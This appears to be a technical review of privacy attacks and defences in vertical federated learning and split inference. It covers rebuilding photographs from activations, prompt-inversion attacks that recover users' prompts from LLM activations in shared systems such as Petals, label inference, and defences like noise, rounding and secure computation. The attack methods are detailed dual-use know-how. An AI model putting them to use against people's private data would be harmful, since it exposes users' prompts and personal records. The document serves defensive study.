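In the attacks on scores, a secure protocol or a trusted coordinator kept the activations from the bank. Many systems leave out that protection because it takes time and computing power, so the bank receives the numbers that the fintech company's part of the model produced for each applicant. Similarly, in split or collaborative inference, a phone runs the first few layers of a large model and sends the result to a cloud service that runs the rest. Most experiments on activations study this setup and treat the cloud service as the honest-but-curious attacker.

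### Why activations reveal more than scores

The parties compute the score from the activations, so the score can't reveal anything about the fintech company's features that the activations don't. In the simplest models, the two reveal the same amount. In the logistic regression, for example, the bank could work out the company's partial result of −1.1 from the score. The activations reveal more than the score when the company runs a neural network. If its last layer has 16 neurons, the bank gets 16 numbers that depend on deposits and purchases, instead of the single number in an approve-or-refuse score.

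Activations are also easier to use than scores, because the company computes them from its own data alone. A bank that starts from a score has to separate the effects of its own features from those of the company's. The final layers of a neural network mix these effects, so the bank can't separate them by subtraction.

The difference is largest in language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses 4,096 numbers per token and has a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, according to *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025). Identifying one token out of 120,000 takes about 17 bits, slightly more than a single 16-bit number can hold.

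A long list of activations can still reveal little about the input. A layer might repeat the same combination of features in all its outputs, and deeper layers tend to discard whatever doesn't help the prediction. Only experiments can show how much information about the input remains in the activations.

### Rebuilding a photograph from its activations

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, ran five attacks on the same ResNet-18, trained to classify photographs of celebrities 64 pixels square. They cut the model at three different depths and gave the attacker the activations at the cut and the parameters of the client's layers.

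The oldest of these attacks is a search, much like the one Jiang and colleagues used on scores. The server adjusts the pixels of a random image until the client's layers produce nearly the same activations from it. In symbols, it looks for the image x that minimises

d(M(x), h) + λR(x),

where M stands for the client's layers, h for the observed activations and d for the distance between the two. R is a penalty on implausible images, and λ sets its weight. The simplest penalty discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because real photographs are mostly smooth. A later version replaces it with a network that has learned what natural images look like.

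An inverse network takes more preparation but is much faster to use, because each reconstruction needs only one pass through it. To prepare it, the server runs public photographs through the client's layers and trains the network to turn the activations back into the photographs.

Other attacks add a generative prior, usually a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic picture, in this case a face. The server searches over these numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is a face. However, the generator may not be able to produce the particular face in the photograph. Qiu and colleagues address this by splitting the generator into parts, a method they call progressive feature optimisation.

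1. The server tries many random inputs to the generator and keeps a promising one as the starting point.
2. It adjusts this input until the generated face produces activations close to the observed ones.
3. It then adjusts the output of the generator's first block directly, and runs only the remaining blocks to produce the image. It repeats this for each later block in turn. The early blocks control the overall look of the face, and the later ones control fine detail.
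4. At every block, it keeps the values within a fixed distance of where they started, so that the picture doesn't fall apart.

The table gives reconstruction quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher means closer to the original. A value of 33 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 2% of the brightness range, 27 to about 4%, 22 to about 8% and 14 to about 20%.

| Attack | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut |
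|---|---|---|---|
| Search with smoothness penalty | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| Search with learned image model | 28.9 | 24.0 | 19.1 |
| Inverse network | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| Search through a face generator | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| Progressive feature optimisation | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |

Every attack became less effective as the client ran more layers, but by different amounts. The simplest search was nearly as good as the inverse network at the early cut and much worse at the late one. This would be expected if deeper layers discard detail, since many different images would then produce almost the same activations and the attacker would depend more on what it already knows about faces.

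The best figures also depend on favourable conditions. The generator was trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs as the classifier, although on different people. With a generator trained on a separate collection, the results fell to 31.9, 24.9 and 18.9. With larger photographs and a much deeper classifier, they were 21.6, 19.5 and 16.0. When the attacker didn't know the parameters and could only submit images and look at the activations, they were 19.3, 17.5 and 14.3. A face generator always returns a face, so a sharp result doesn't prove that it shows the right person. Qiu and colleagues measured how similar the images were but didn't test whether anyone could identify the people in them.

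A server that has neither the parameters of the client's layers nor a way to submit its own images can try to build a shadow copy of those layers. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, describe one such attack, UnSplit, in which the server needs to know only the structure of the client's layers. The server starts with a blank image and random weights, then alternates between adjusting the image and adjusting the weights, holding the other fixed, until the copy reproduces the client's activations. When Semenov and colleagues ran UnSplit's published code, it rebuilt images well if the client had a single layer, but the images were badly degraded at deeper cuts.

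A server that breaks the protocol can do more during training. In the feature-space hijacking attack, it sends the client false corrections that steer the client's layers towards behaviour the server already knows how to reverse. The attack requires public data of the same kind as the client's. Khan and Michalas (2025) note in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that a server can't begin this attack at prediction time, because it sends no corrections then. But layers steered during training would remain easy to reverse afterwards.

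### The argument that a simple transformation is enough

Semenov and colleagues used these two attacks to argue that a server can't reconstruct the features if it knows nothing about the data beforehand, and that a small change to the client's layers is enough to stop the best-known attacks.

Take a customer of the fintech company whose deposits are 0.3 and whose purchases are 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the company's weights are 3 and 4. The activation is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. If the deposits were 0.4, the purchases 0.3 and the weights 4 and 3, the activation would also be 2.5. A bank that knows neither the weights nor what typical deposits look like can't tell these cases apart. Swapping two columns is one example of an orthogonal transformation, which is any rotation or reflection of the data. If X is the company's table, W its weights and U such a transformation,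 then

XW = (XU)(UᵀW),

because U multiplied by its transpose Uᵀ cancels out. Semenov and colleagues prove that the match lasts through training with ordinary gradient descent, since rotated data produce rotated corrections. Infinitely many different tables therefore lead to exactly the same messages at every step. With the Adam optimiser, the messages no longer match exactly. For a certain class of models, though, they prove that training still reaches the same final loss.

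The result also holds against some stronger attackers. If the server knows the starting weights or sends false corrections, the client can defend itself by applying a secret rotation to its data first. This rotation resembles the secret column mixing that Rassouli and colleagues proposed.

The argument applies to dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. It doesn't apply to the convolutional layers used in image models, in which each output depends only on a small patch of the picture. A rotation would mix pixels from all over the picture, and no set of convolutional weights can undo that. The papers that introduced UnSplit and the hijacking attack tested them only on convolutional models, so Semenov and colleagues tried them on clients with dense layers.

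UnSplit found inputs that reproduced the activations of handwritten digits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00000003, but the recovered images were wrong. The hijacking attack reconstructed digits and pictures of clothing when the client used convolutional layers, but failed completely when it used a dense layer. Switching to dense layers reduced accuracy slightly on digits (from 98.7% to 98.4%) and clothing (from 89.2% to 88.3%), and more on small colour photographs (from 93.6% to 89.3%).

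The numerical measures of leakage are less clear than the published images. Semenov and colleagues prefer FID, which compares the overall look of two sets of images, to the average squared error. FID favours the dense model on the clothing images and the convolutional model on the colour photographs, while squared error favours the opposite model in each case.

A bank usually knows more about its partner's data than the proof assumes. Even if it knows only that deposits and purchases lie between 0 and 1, it can rule out every rotation that makes some customer's deposits negative. If it knows the true features of about as many customers as the company has columns, it can solve for the weights of a single dense layer, including the secret rotation. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, the bank can then normally calculate everyone else's features exactly. An inverse network can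 also undo the rotation, because it learns from real pairs of inputs and activations.

So the proof and the successful attacks don't contradict each other. The failure of the hijacking attack is a separate finding, because that attacker did have public data. Semenov and colleagues report that the attack's networks came to produce only a handful of outputs during training. A better attack might overcome this problem, so the failure may not mean that the information is missing.

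They add that the argument may not carry over to language, because text is discrete. A pixel or a bank balance can take almost any value, but a token must come from a fixed list, which anyone with the model has.

### Prompts in language models that several machines run

The largest open language models need more memory than most people's computers have. Hugging Face and Yandex Research built Petals, a system in which volunteers each run a few consecutive layers and pass the activations to the next volunteer. The user normally runs the first layers, so the text of the prompt stays on the user's machine. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, asked whether another volunteer could recover the prompt from the activations. The weights in such a system are usually public, so any volunteer could mount a white-box attack,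 and could store the activations to work on later.

The attack is easier on language models because they process text from left to right, so the activations at a given position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can try every token in the vocabulary as the first one, keep the one whose activations match, and move on to the second. Qu and colleagues argue that this would recover the whole prompt exactly, but it means running the earlier layers once for every token in the vocabulary at each position. To reduce this computation, their attack first searches for input values that reproduce the activations, with a penalty for moving away from the values of real tokens. At each position it then tests only the ten tokens nearest to the result and the ten that a smaller language model predicts are most likely to come next.

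The attack was tested on a 65-billion-parameter Llama model split between up to five machines. With four machines, the attacker was the last one and had to work back through 60 layers. It recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. In one example, it recovered almost the whole review word for word but turned flight JP650 into "pp250" and 28 August into 8 August. Names and other key terms were harder, and it recovered only 66% of them in full.

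Some users adapt an open model by making small, private changes to its weights. Without knowing the changes to the earlier layers, the attacker still recovered 85.4% of the tokens from one such model with 65 billion parameters.

Dong and colleagues consider another attacker, an outside auditor who receives activations to check a model for unsafe behaviour. Using all the model's weights, they recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 with an F1 score of 86.9, which combines the share of the prompt's tokens recovered with the share of guesses that were correct. For an attacker without the weights, they trained a network to translate activations back into text. This attack required text similar to the victim's and the activations the model produced for it, and its F1 score was 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

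*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes three attacks, each assuming the attacker has fewer resources than the one before. In the second, the attacker can query the model without limit but has only text unlike the target prompts. In the third, the attacker has few queries and no outside text. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, ran an attack from that paper that uses a classifier to guess the token at each position without knowing the model's components. With the model cut after its fourth layer, the classifier recovered 87% to 97% of the tokens in medical notes, court documents and airline reviews.

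| Study | What the attacker knows | Where the attacker sits | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | all weights | after 60 layers | 88.4% of tokens |
| Qu and colleagues | public weights, not the user's adjustments | after 60 layers | 85.4% of tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | all weights | middle layer | F1 of 86.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | no weights, similar text | one internal layer | F1 of 81.6 |
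| Noorbakhsh and colleagues | no model components, activations with known text | after 4 layers | 87–97% of tokens |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Qu and colleagues count a token only if it is in the right place.

Splitting a model at a later layer protects text much less than it protects photographs. On medical notes, Noorbakhsh and colleagues recovered 84.7% of the tokens after layer 4 of a 32-layer language model and 81.1% after layer 16. In Qu and colleagues' test with five machines, recovery fell only from 93.2% after 16 layers to 87.5% after 64. The fixed vocabulary of language models probably explains the difference. If a layer blurs the activations slightly, a reconstructed photograph gets slightly worse, but the attacker still picks the right token as long as it remains the closest match.

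### Inferring the other party's labels

The bank also needs to keep its approval decisions private from the fintech company, which is only supposed to contribute features. But the bank's labels shaped the company's layers during training, so the outputs for approved and refused applicants may look different. In one attack, the company sorts its own outputs into clusters and treats each cluster as a label. In another, called model completion, it finds out the outcomes of a few applicants and uses them to train a final layer on top of its own part of the model. It can then guess the outcomes of new applicants.

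In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the success of these attacks is largely an illusion. They suspected that the attacks work only when the labels match obvious groupings in the data, such as the ten digits in a set of handwritten numbers. To test this, they gave the joint model new tasks, such as deciding whether a digit is odd or even. The joint model stayed as accurate, but the reported accuracy of the model-completion attack fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

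Most of that fall comes from the way they calculate accuracy. To allow for the smaller number of classes, they divide the attack's accuracy by the chance rate of the new task and multiply by the chance rate of the original. Chance is 50% for odd or even and 10% for ten digits, so an attacker who was right every time would score 20%. A score of 18.7% means the attacker was right about 93% of the time. (If 18.7% were the unscaled accuracy, the attacker could reverse every answer and be right 81.3% of the time.) The clustering attack's score fell from 85.5% to 17.0%, but its unscaled accuracy on the new task was 85%. On small colour photographs, with five new classes instead of ten, the model-completion attack's unscaled accuracy rose from 29.6% to 47%.

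The attacks did not always do well, and on photographs of house numbers, clustering fell from an already weak 20.5% to chance. But the experiment doesn't show that the attacks generally fail when the task changes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that layers nearer the output contain more information about the label. The proof assumes that the network's last layer produces the label, but the bank's records of past decisions exist independently of the network. A layer can't contain more information about those decisions than the features that went into it. Later layers may just make that information easier to use.

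Their second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the original labels. They moved the cut three layers earlier, so the passive party ran fewer layers and the active party more. On house numbers, the clustering attack fell from 73.0% to 20.5% and model completion from 83.9% to 64.5%. On digits, model completion barely changed, from 96.5% to 93.9%. The joint model lost no accuracy.

Cutting the model at an earlier layer protects the bank's decisions, but Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that it makes the fintech company's features easier to rebuild. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between the two companies' interests but leave measuring it to future work.

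### Defences applied to the activations

The most obvious defence is to add random noise to the activations before sending them. Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured how much this worsens the model's predictions in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model split after the fourth layer. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The noise in the table is Gaussian (bell-shaped) or Laplace (more sharply peaked, with more extreme values). NoPeek is a training method that penalises statistical dependence between the inputs and the activations.

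| Defence | Reviews: tokens recovered | Reviews: perplexity | Court documents: tokens recovered | Court documents: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 33 | 94.7% | 10 |
| Weak Gaussian noise | 76.4% | 46 | 89.4% | 12 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 17.2% | 2,537 | 56.2% | 903 |
| Weak Laplace noise | 64.9% | 75 | 85.8% | 17 |
| NoPeek | 81.7% | 259 | 92.5% | 67 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 50.8% | 90 | 51.2% | 12 |

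Weak noise leaves most of the text recoverable, while strong noise makes the model useless. Qu and colleagues found the same problem at a later point in a model, where noise strong enough to damage the output still left 79.5% of the tokens recoverable. Dong and colleagues tested noise, rounding and two other defences, and none stopped their black-box attack without greatly harming the model.

The adapters in the last row are Noorbakhsh and colleagues' defence. After each of the client's layers, an extra module compresses the activations for each token from 4,096 numbers to 256 and then expands them again. The modules learn to keep the model's predictions good while a simulated attacker tries to recover the text. Many earlier defences instead add a small learned correction to the activations. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo such a correction, because different activations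 remain different after it is added. In their tests, these corrections held the simulated attacker to about 50% recovery, but a new attacker trained afterwards recovered more than 85%.

Their own comparison has a related flaw. The 50.8% and 51.2% in the table match the figures they report elsewhere for the simulated attacker. For an attacker trained afresh, they report 63.4% on reviews and 53.8% on court documents. With those figures, the adapters are still far better than noise on court documents. On reviews, the adapters protect about as well as weak Laplace noise and damage the model more.

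Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove an upper limit on any attacker's success, which depends on how much information fits through the bottleneck. With a bottleneck of 256 numbers, the limit is too loose to constrain an attacker. Even at one bit per number, the bottleneck could hold 256 bits, and identifying a token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15.

*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) aims to reduce the noise needed to protect images by sending less information. It converts each image into 64 frequency components, as JPEG compression does, and deletes the low-frequency ones, which contain most of what people see. It then trains the client's layer to drop information that doesn't help the classification, and finally adds noise. The method was tested on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

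| Frequency components kept | Classifier's accuracy | Attacker's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 73.3% | 0.084 |
| 41 | 69.1% | 0.150 |
| 32 | 36.5% | 0.234 |
| 18 | 10.0% | 0.249 |

In the last row the classifier is guessing at random, so 0.249 is probably close to the error of an attacker who learns nothing. The attacker's error in the first row is a third of that, so the reconstructions still contain much of the picture. The accuracy of 73.3% is also low compared with the 93.6% that Semenov and colleagues reached on the same photographs with an undefended convolutional model, although their model had a different design. Deleting the low frequencies does help, since without that step the classifier needed more noise to meet the same privacy target and its accuracy was 62.7%. The defence takes 6.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.26 for running the client's layer alone.

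Deng and colleagues choose the amount of noise with a mathematical bound on how well anyone can reverse the activations. An older bound of the same type is easier to follow. It says that the attacker's average squared error per input value is at least

1/dFIL, where dFIL = Tr(JᵀJ)/(d × σ²).

Here d is the number of input values, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and J measures how strongly each activation responds to a change in each input. Tr(JᵀJ) is the sum of the squared entries of J. Suppose the fintech company sends 3 × deposits plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then dFIL is 9/0.09 = 100, and the bank's average squared error is at least 0.01, which means a typical error of at least 0.1. The company can also choose the error it wants to guarantee and calculate how much noise it needs.

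This bound comes from the Cramér–Rao inequality, which covers only attackers whose estimates are right on average for every possible input. An attacker who uses outside knowledge, for instance by proposing only realistic faces, can achieve a lower error than the bound.

Qiu and colleagues tested their face-generator attack against three defences at the early cut. NoPeek reduced the quality of the reconstructions from 33.1 to 22.4 decibels, about as much as moving the cut from early to late. Removing part of the activations reduced it only to 31.2, and training the client's layers to resist reversal reduced it only to 29.1. Qiu and colleagues don't report how the defences affected the model's accuracy.

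Qu and colleagues told the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, another system for sharing the work, about their attack 60 days before publishing it. The researchers advise users to keep sensitive information out of prompts or to share the work only with participants they trust.

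## Tests of defences that alter or withhold the scores

A secure protocol can hide the activations, but the bank still needs a prediction, and the attacks on hidden features use that prediction. The companies can make it less informative before the bank sees it by adding noise to the scores, rounding or compressing them, keeping little more than their order, or releasing only the predicted class.

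All of these defences can make the model's predictions less useful to the bank. Rassouli and colleagues give the example of a bank that can approve only a limited number of applications. If two applicants have approval scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the bank should approve the second one first, but it can't tell which applicant scored higher if it learns only that the model would approve both.

A bank that sets interest rates needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 6% of borrowers with a default score of 0.06 default. If the bank loses the whole loan whenever a borrower defaults, it breaks even at an interest rate of 6.4% for a borrower with a score of 0.06 and 16.3% for one with a score of 0.14. Rounded to one decimal, both scores become 0.1, and the bank would charge both borrowers 11.1%.

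The results also depend on whether the attacker takes the defence into account. A bank that helps to run a joint model will often know how the system processes the scores. But Luo, Jiang and Madabushi, each with colleagues, tested defences by running existing attacks on the altered scores as if they had not been altered. The worked example with three classes shows roughly what a bank that used this knowledge could do.

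### Noise

Jiang and colleagues gave each company half the features and added Gaussian noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They measured the accuracy of both the attack and the model at each setting. A standard deviation of 0.1 balanced privacy and accuracy fairly well, but too much noise made the model's predictions much worse.

The applicant in the worked example has scores of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. Noise of 0.1 would make the last score negative about 31% of the time, and the bank cannot take the logarithm of a negative number. The noise would almost never change this applicant's predicted class, but it would reverse the decision about 39% of the time for a borderline applicant with scores of 0.52 and 0.48.

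Madabushi and colleagues tested much stronger noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1, judging by their settings and the standard formula. At the stronger level, accuracy fell by 64 percentage points on handwritten digits, 56 on the Drive data and 11 on census records. They list gains of 44 and 60 points on the two sets of colour photographs. Gains that large are impossible because the models' accuracy was already above 70%, so these are probably losses too. Their comparison leaves out the noise level that Jiang and colleagues preferred, so it doesn't show how well noise can work.

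The amounts of noise were chosen to satisfy differential privacy, on the assumption that a different record would change the scores by at most 0.1. But a different applicant can change a score from 0 to 1, so even this much noise doesn't provide the stated guarantee for the person being scored. Luo and colleagues consider differential privacy unsuitable here because it would require roughly the same prediction for everyone.

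If the coordinator draws new noise for every request, a bank can also ask about the same applicant 100 times and average the scores, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.01.

Rassouli and colleagues designed noise that most increases the error of equality solving for a given amount of distortion. The coordinator adds it to the weighted totals before converting them into scores. The winning class gets at least as much noise as any other, so the prediction stays the same. In theory, the attacker's error grows without limit as the noise grows, but they point out that a real attacker would clip its estimates to between 0 and 1.

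In the first of their two versions, the noise depends only on the model's weights, the predicted class and a fixed noise budget, so a white-box bank that knows the budget could calculate the noise and subtract it. Their other defence, in which the fintech company secretly mixes its columns, made every attack they tried less accurate and left the scores almost unchanged. However, they state that it fails if the bank learns how the company mixed the columns.

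Jiang and colleagues also tried the standard method for differentially private training, which adds noise during training. At ε = 10 it did not effectively prevent the attack, and smaller values made the model less accurate. The method protects the people in the training data, not the new applicant whose features the attacker wants. Private set intersection did not help either, because the bank still knows which applicant each score belongs to.

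### Rounding

Suppose the coordinator rounds the worked example's scores to 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05. The gaps between the logarithms become 2.386 and 0.470, and the bank's equations are

0.0003 × deposits + 0.01 × purchases = 2.486

−0.0002 × deposits + 0.03 × purchases = −1.580

With the scores rounded to two decimals, the estimates are about 8,218 for deposits and 2.1 for the number of purchases, compared with true values of 8,000 and 3. Rounding therefore protects the number of purchases to some extent but hardly protects the deposits.

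Rounded to one decimal place, the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0. Zero has no logarithm, so the bank loses the second equation and can't solve for two unknowns.

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern on two datasets. Rounding the scores to three decimals made little difference to the equality-solving attack. With one decimal, the attack's error was erratic and higher than that of random guessing. But rounding hardly affected the generative attack, even at one decimal. The researchers say this is because low-precision scores still reflect how the two companies' features vary together.

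A bank that knows the scores are rounded can also estimate a single applicant's deposits more accurately. A score of 0.0 means that the real score is below 0.05, and 0.1 means that it is between 0.05 and 0.15. If the bank also knows that customers make between 0 and 10 purchases, it can narrow the applicant's deposits to between about 6,800 and 10,000. With two decimals, the range is about 7,900 to 8,500. Rounding makes the estimate less precise, but the bank still learns roughly how much money the applicant has.

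Rounding rarely changes the predicted class. In tests by Madabushi and colleagues, rounding to one decimal lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points, and rounding to two lowered it by at most 0.05. Some loss is likely with many classes, because scores of 0.42 and 0.38 both become 0.4 and the bank can't tell which was higher. A bank that prices loans loses more, as the example of the two borrowers shows, and accuracy figures don't include that loss.

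### Purifying

A coordinator can also pass the scores through an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (2020) introduced this defence, called purifying, against two attacks on training data. The autoencoder brings different people's scores closer together, so they contain less detail about each person.

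Jiang and colleagues adapted purification to joint predictions. Their autoencoder had one hidden layer, half as wide as the list of scores. They trained one version on real scores. They trained another on random numbers, because in practice the companies would need the autoencoder before the joint model exists. Purification protected the hidden features well and reduced accuracy very little, and the version trained on random numbers balanced protection and accuracy even better. *Purifier* (2022), a later version designed to defend against attacks on training data, also reports a negligible loss of utility.

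An autoencoder doesn't add randomness, so a bank with a copy of it could attach the copy to the end of the joint model and run the gradient-based search until the purified scores match the ones it received. A bank without a copy could try to imitate the autoencoder if it knows some people's hidden features, because it can then calculate their original scores and compare them with the purified ones. The narrow layer would still limit the attack. In the Drive data, the 11 scores would have to pass through five or six neurons, so the bank would get at most six independent equations instead of ten. Jiang and colleagues don't describe testing against such an attacker.

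The "negligible" loss here refers to the predicted class. Purification makes the scores within a class more alike, which reduces the differences a bank needs to rank or price applicants.

### Keeping the order of the classes

The defence PRIVEE hides the size of the scores but keeps the classes in the same order. A coordinator that both companies trust applies it to every prediction:

1. The coordinator divides the range from 0 to 1 into as many equal parts as there are classes.
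2. It draws a random number u for each class. The class with the highest score gets a number from the top part, the next class gets one from the part below, and so on.
3. It multiplies each score by 1 + σu. The strength σ is 0.48/ρ, where ρ is a setting that the companies choose, and a smaller ρ means a larger change.
4. In one version, it then subtracts 2/K from every result, where K is the number of classes.

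With ρ = 0.1, σ is 4.8. Suppose the coordinator draws 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for the applicant in the worked example. The scores 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049 become 3.53, −0.38 and −0.57. Larger scores get larger multipliers, so the order and the predicted class never change. The calculation takes 1.6 milliseconds with 10 classes and 145 milliseconds with 10,000. Order-preserving encryption, which replaces each score with a coded value that sorts the same way, takes 17 milliseconds with 10 classes and about 7 seconds with 10,000.

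Madabushi and colleagues report that PRIVEE raised the attacker's error to up to 30 times its level under the strongest competing defence. The table gives the errors for their version of the generative attack, at the middle of three attack strengths. PRIVEE-U is the method described above. PRIVEE-U+, which they recommend for models with many classes, uses a separate σ for each class.

| Defence | Handwritten digits | Drive | Census records |
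|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.232 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.106 | 0.143 | 0.229 |
| Order-preserving encryption | 0.307 | 0.348 | 0.274 |
| Noise (ε = 0.5) | 0.965 | 1.019 | 1.117 |
| PRIVEE-U | 20.491 | 16.074 | 6.548 |
| PRIVEE-U+ | 2.503 | 2.401 | 3.908 |

The ratio of 30 exaggerates the difference. The errors in the encryption, noise and PRIVEE rows are all above 0.25, so these attacks do worse than always guessing 0.5, and an error of 20 doesn't protect anyone better than an error of 1. The errors are this large because the attack searches for features that would make the model return 3.53, which is impossible because real scores never exceed 1.

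Some of the reported errors may measure how far PRIVEE moved the confidence scores, rather than how far the attack's guesses were from the true features. Madabushi and colleagues report errors of up to 41.8 for the gradient-based attack, although their settings keep every guess between 0 and 1. In the appendix, they describe these errors as the difference between reconstructed and original confidence scores. On handwritten digits, the top score is usually close to 1, and PRIVEE-U turns it into about 5.4, a squared change of about 19. The errors they report for this attack with 5 to 25 companies are between 19.0 and 20.6. The similarity supports this reading, though it could be a coincidence.

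They left out equality solving because it needs unaltered scores. A bank that knows the method can approximate those scores, because it knows which part of the range each random number came from. In the worked example, the bank adds back 2/3 and divides by the smallest and largest possible multipliers. This places the second score between 0.068 and 0.110 and the third between 0.037 and 0.096. The three scores must add up to 1, so the top score is between 0.79 and 0.90. If the bank also knows that customers make between 0 and 10 purchases, the deposits must be between about 6,800 and 8,900. Madabushi and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of scores fit any single release. This is true here too, but all of those sets lie within these limits.

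The protection weakens further if the bank repeats its request, because the coordinator draws new random numbers each time. The lowest value that the bank has seen for a class gets closer and closer to the lowest possible one, which the bank can convert back into the score. Madabushi and colleagues calculate the expected error after T requests for a class with score c as

c × σ / (K × (1 + σL) × (T + 1)),

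where L is the bottom of that class's part of the range. After 100 requests in the worked example, the expected error is 0.003 for the top score and less than 0.001 for the others, which is nearly as precise as scores with three decimals. Simulations with up to 1,000 requests agreed closely with the formula.

They recommend limiting repeated queries. The limit would have to apply to each applicant and not just to identical requests, since the bank could change the applicant's income slightly each time and correct for the change afterwards. The coordinator could also store its first answer and return it for repeated queries.

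Madabushi and colleagues state that PRIVEE offers no differential-privacy guarantee and gives no protection if the coordinator colludes with the bank. They leave tasks that need calibrated scores to future work.

The bank may also lose its ranking of applicants, because PRIVEE preserves only the order of the classes for each person. Suppose a two-class model gives two applicants approval scores of 0.7 and 0.8. With ρ = 0.1, the lower-scoring applicant would get the higher released score about 28% of the time.

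### Releasing only the label

The coordinator can withhold the scores and release only the predicted class. Jiang and colleagues found that this clearly reduced attack accuracy and left the model's accuracy unchanged. In the worked example, the bank would learn only that the applicant belongs to class 1, which is compatible with almost any amount of deposits. This defence does not stop the path-restriction attack on decision trees, which uses only the predicted class.

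A bank that is willing to enter false data can get much more out of labels. It controls its own features, so it can ask about the same applicant with different incomes until the answer changes. In the worked example, the model switches from class 1 to class 2 when the income passes 9,767. At that point the totals for the two classes are equal, which gives the bank the equation

0.0003 × deposits + 0.01 × purchases = 2.43

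If the number of purchases is between 0 and 10, the deposits must be between about 7,770 and 8,100, a narrower range than the bank gets from a single set of scores rounded to two decimals. If the bank starts with incomes between 0 and 100,000 and halves the range each time, it needs 17 requests.

An honest-but-curious bank wouldn't do this, because submitting false incomes violates the protocol. The fintech company can also prevent this by limiting the number of requests per applicant. Without such a limit, releasing only the label protects the company less than Jiang and colleagues' results suggest.

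Returning only labels also limits the bank the most, because without scores it can no longer choose between two applicants whom the model would approve, or charge them different rates.

### Checks before release

Luo and colleagues suggest checks that could show the companies in advance whether a joint model is too risky, but they don't report testing any.

The simplest check is to compare the number of classes with the number of contributed features. For example, a company that would contribute ten features to a logistic regression with 11 classes should refuse or ask for fewer classes. A model that passes this check can still be vulnerable to the generative attack.

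The companies can make the generative attack less accurate by using secure computation to find which of their features are closely correlated, and then removing those features from the model. The model may not lose much accuracy, because the bank's own columns contain some of the same information. But removing features leaves the bank fewer unknowns to solve for. If a company contributes 12 features to an 11-class model and removes two, the bank can solve for the remaining ten. The companies should therefore count the features again after removing any.

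The companies can also check each prediction before releasing it. If they compute predictions in a secure enclave, the enclave can run the known attacks on each prediction and compare the reconstructed features with the real ones. It releases the prediction only if the reconstruction error is large enough for every company.

Luo and colleagues warn that the enclave's check could slow predictions down enormously, which would rule it out for card payments. The check also covers only the attacks that the enclave runs. If the model has more classes than the company has features, equality solving works for every applicant, so the enclave would withhold all the scores.

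With other models, the defence would withhold scores for only some applicants, and the bank would have to decide on them without the fintech company's data. The bank would also learn from a withheld score that the applicant's hidden features are among those that the attacks recover well.

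## Measurements of encrypted prediction, and of models that no longer need the other party

Changing the scores protects the fintech company's features but makes the predictions less useful to the bank. Encryption avoids this trade-off. With a secure protocol or trusted hardware, the bank can get the exact score without seeing the company's activations, which in a large model are thousands of numbers per applicant. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) describes secure computation as guaranteeing that the output is correct and that nobody learns anything beyond it.

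The best argument for encryption is that it doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker will try. An attacker who knows what typical customers look like can often infer private data from noisy activations, because they still contain information, but can't do so from a properly encrypted message. The companies can also decide how much of the result to release. If the protocol compares the score with a threshold before revealing anything, the bank receives only "approve" or "refuse".

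### Three ways to compute a sum in secret

Suppose the bank has one feature with the value 3 and the fintech company has one with the value 4. The model's weights are 2 and 5, so the result is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26.

With secret sharing, the companies do their arithmetic on a clock with 100 positions, so that 126 counts as 26.

1. The bank picks a random number, 41, and sends it to the company. It keeps 62, because 41 + 62 = 103, which counts as 3.
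2. The company picks 75 at random and sends it to the bank. It keeps 29, because 75 + 29 = 104, which counts as 4.
3. Each applies the weights to the two shares it holds. The bank gets 2 × 62 + 5 × 75 = 499, or 99. The company gets 2 × 41 + 5 × 29 = 227, or 27.
4. The company sends its 27 to the bank, which adds 99 and gets 126, or 26.

The bank learns nothing from the 75, because the company was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its feature was.

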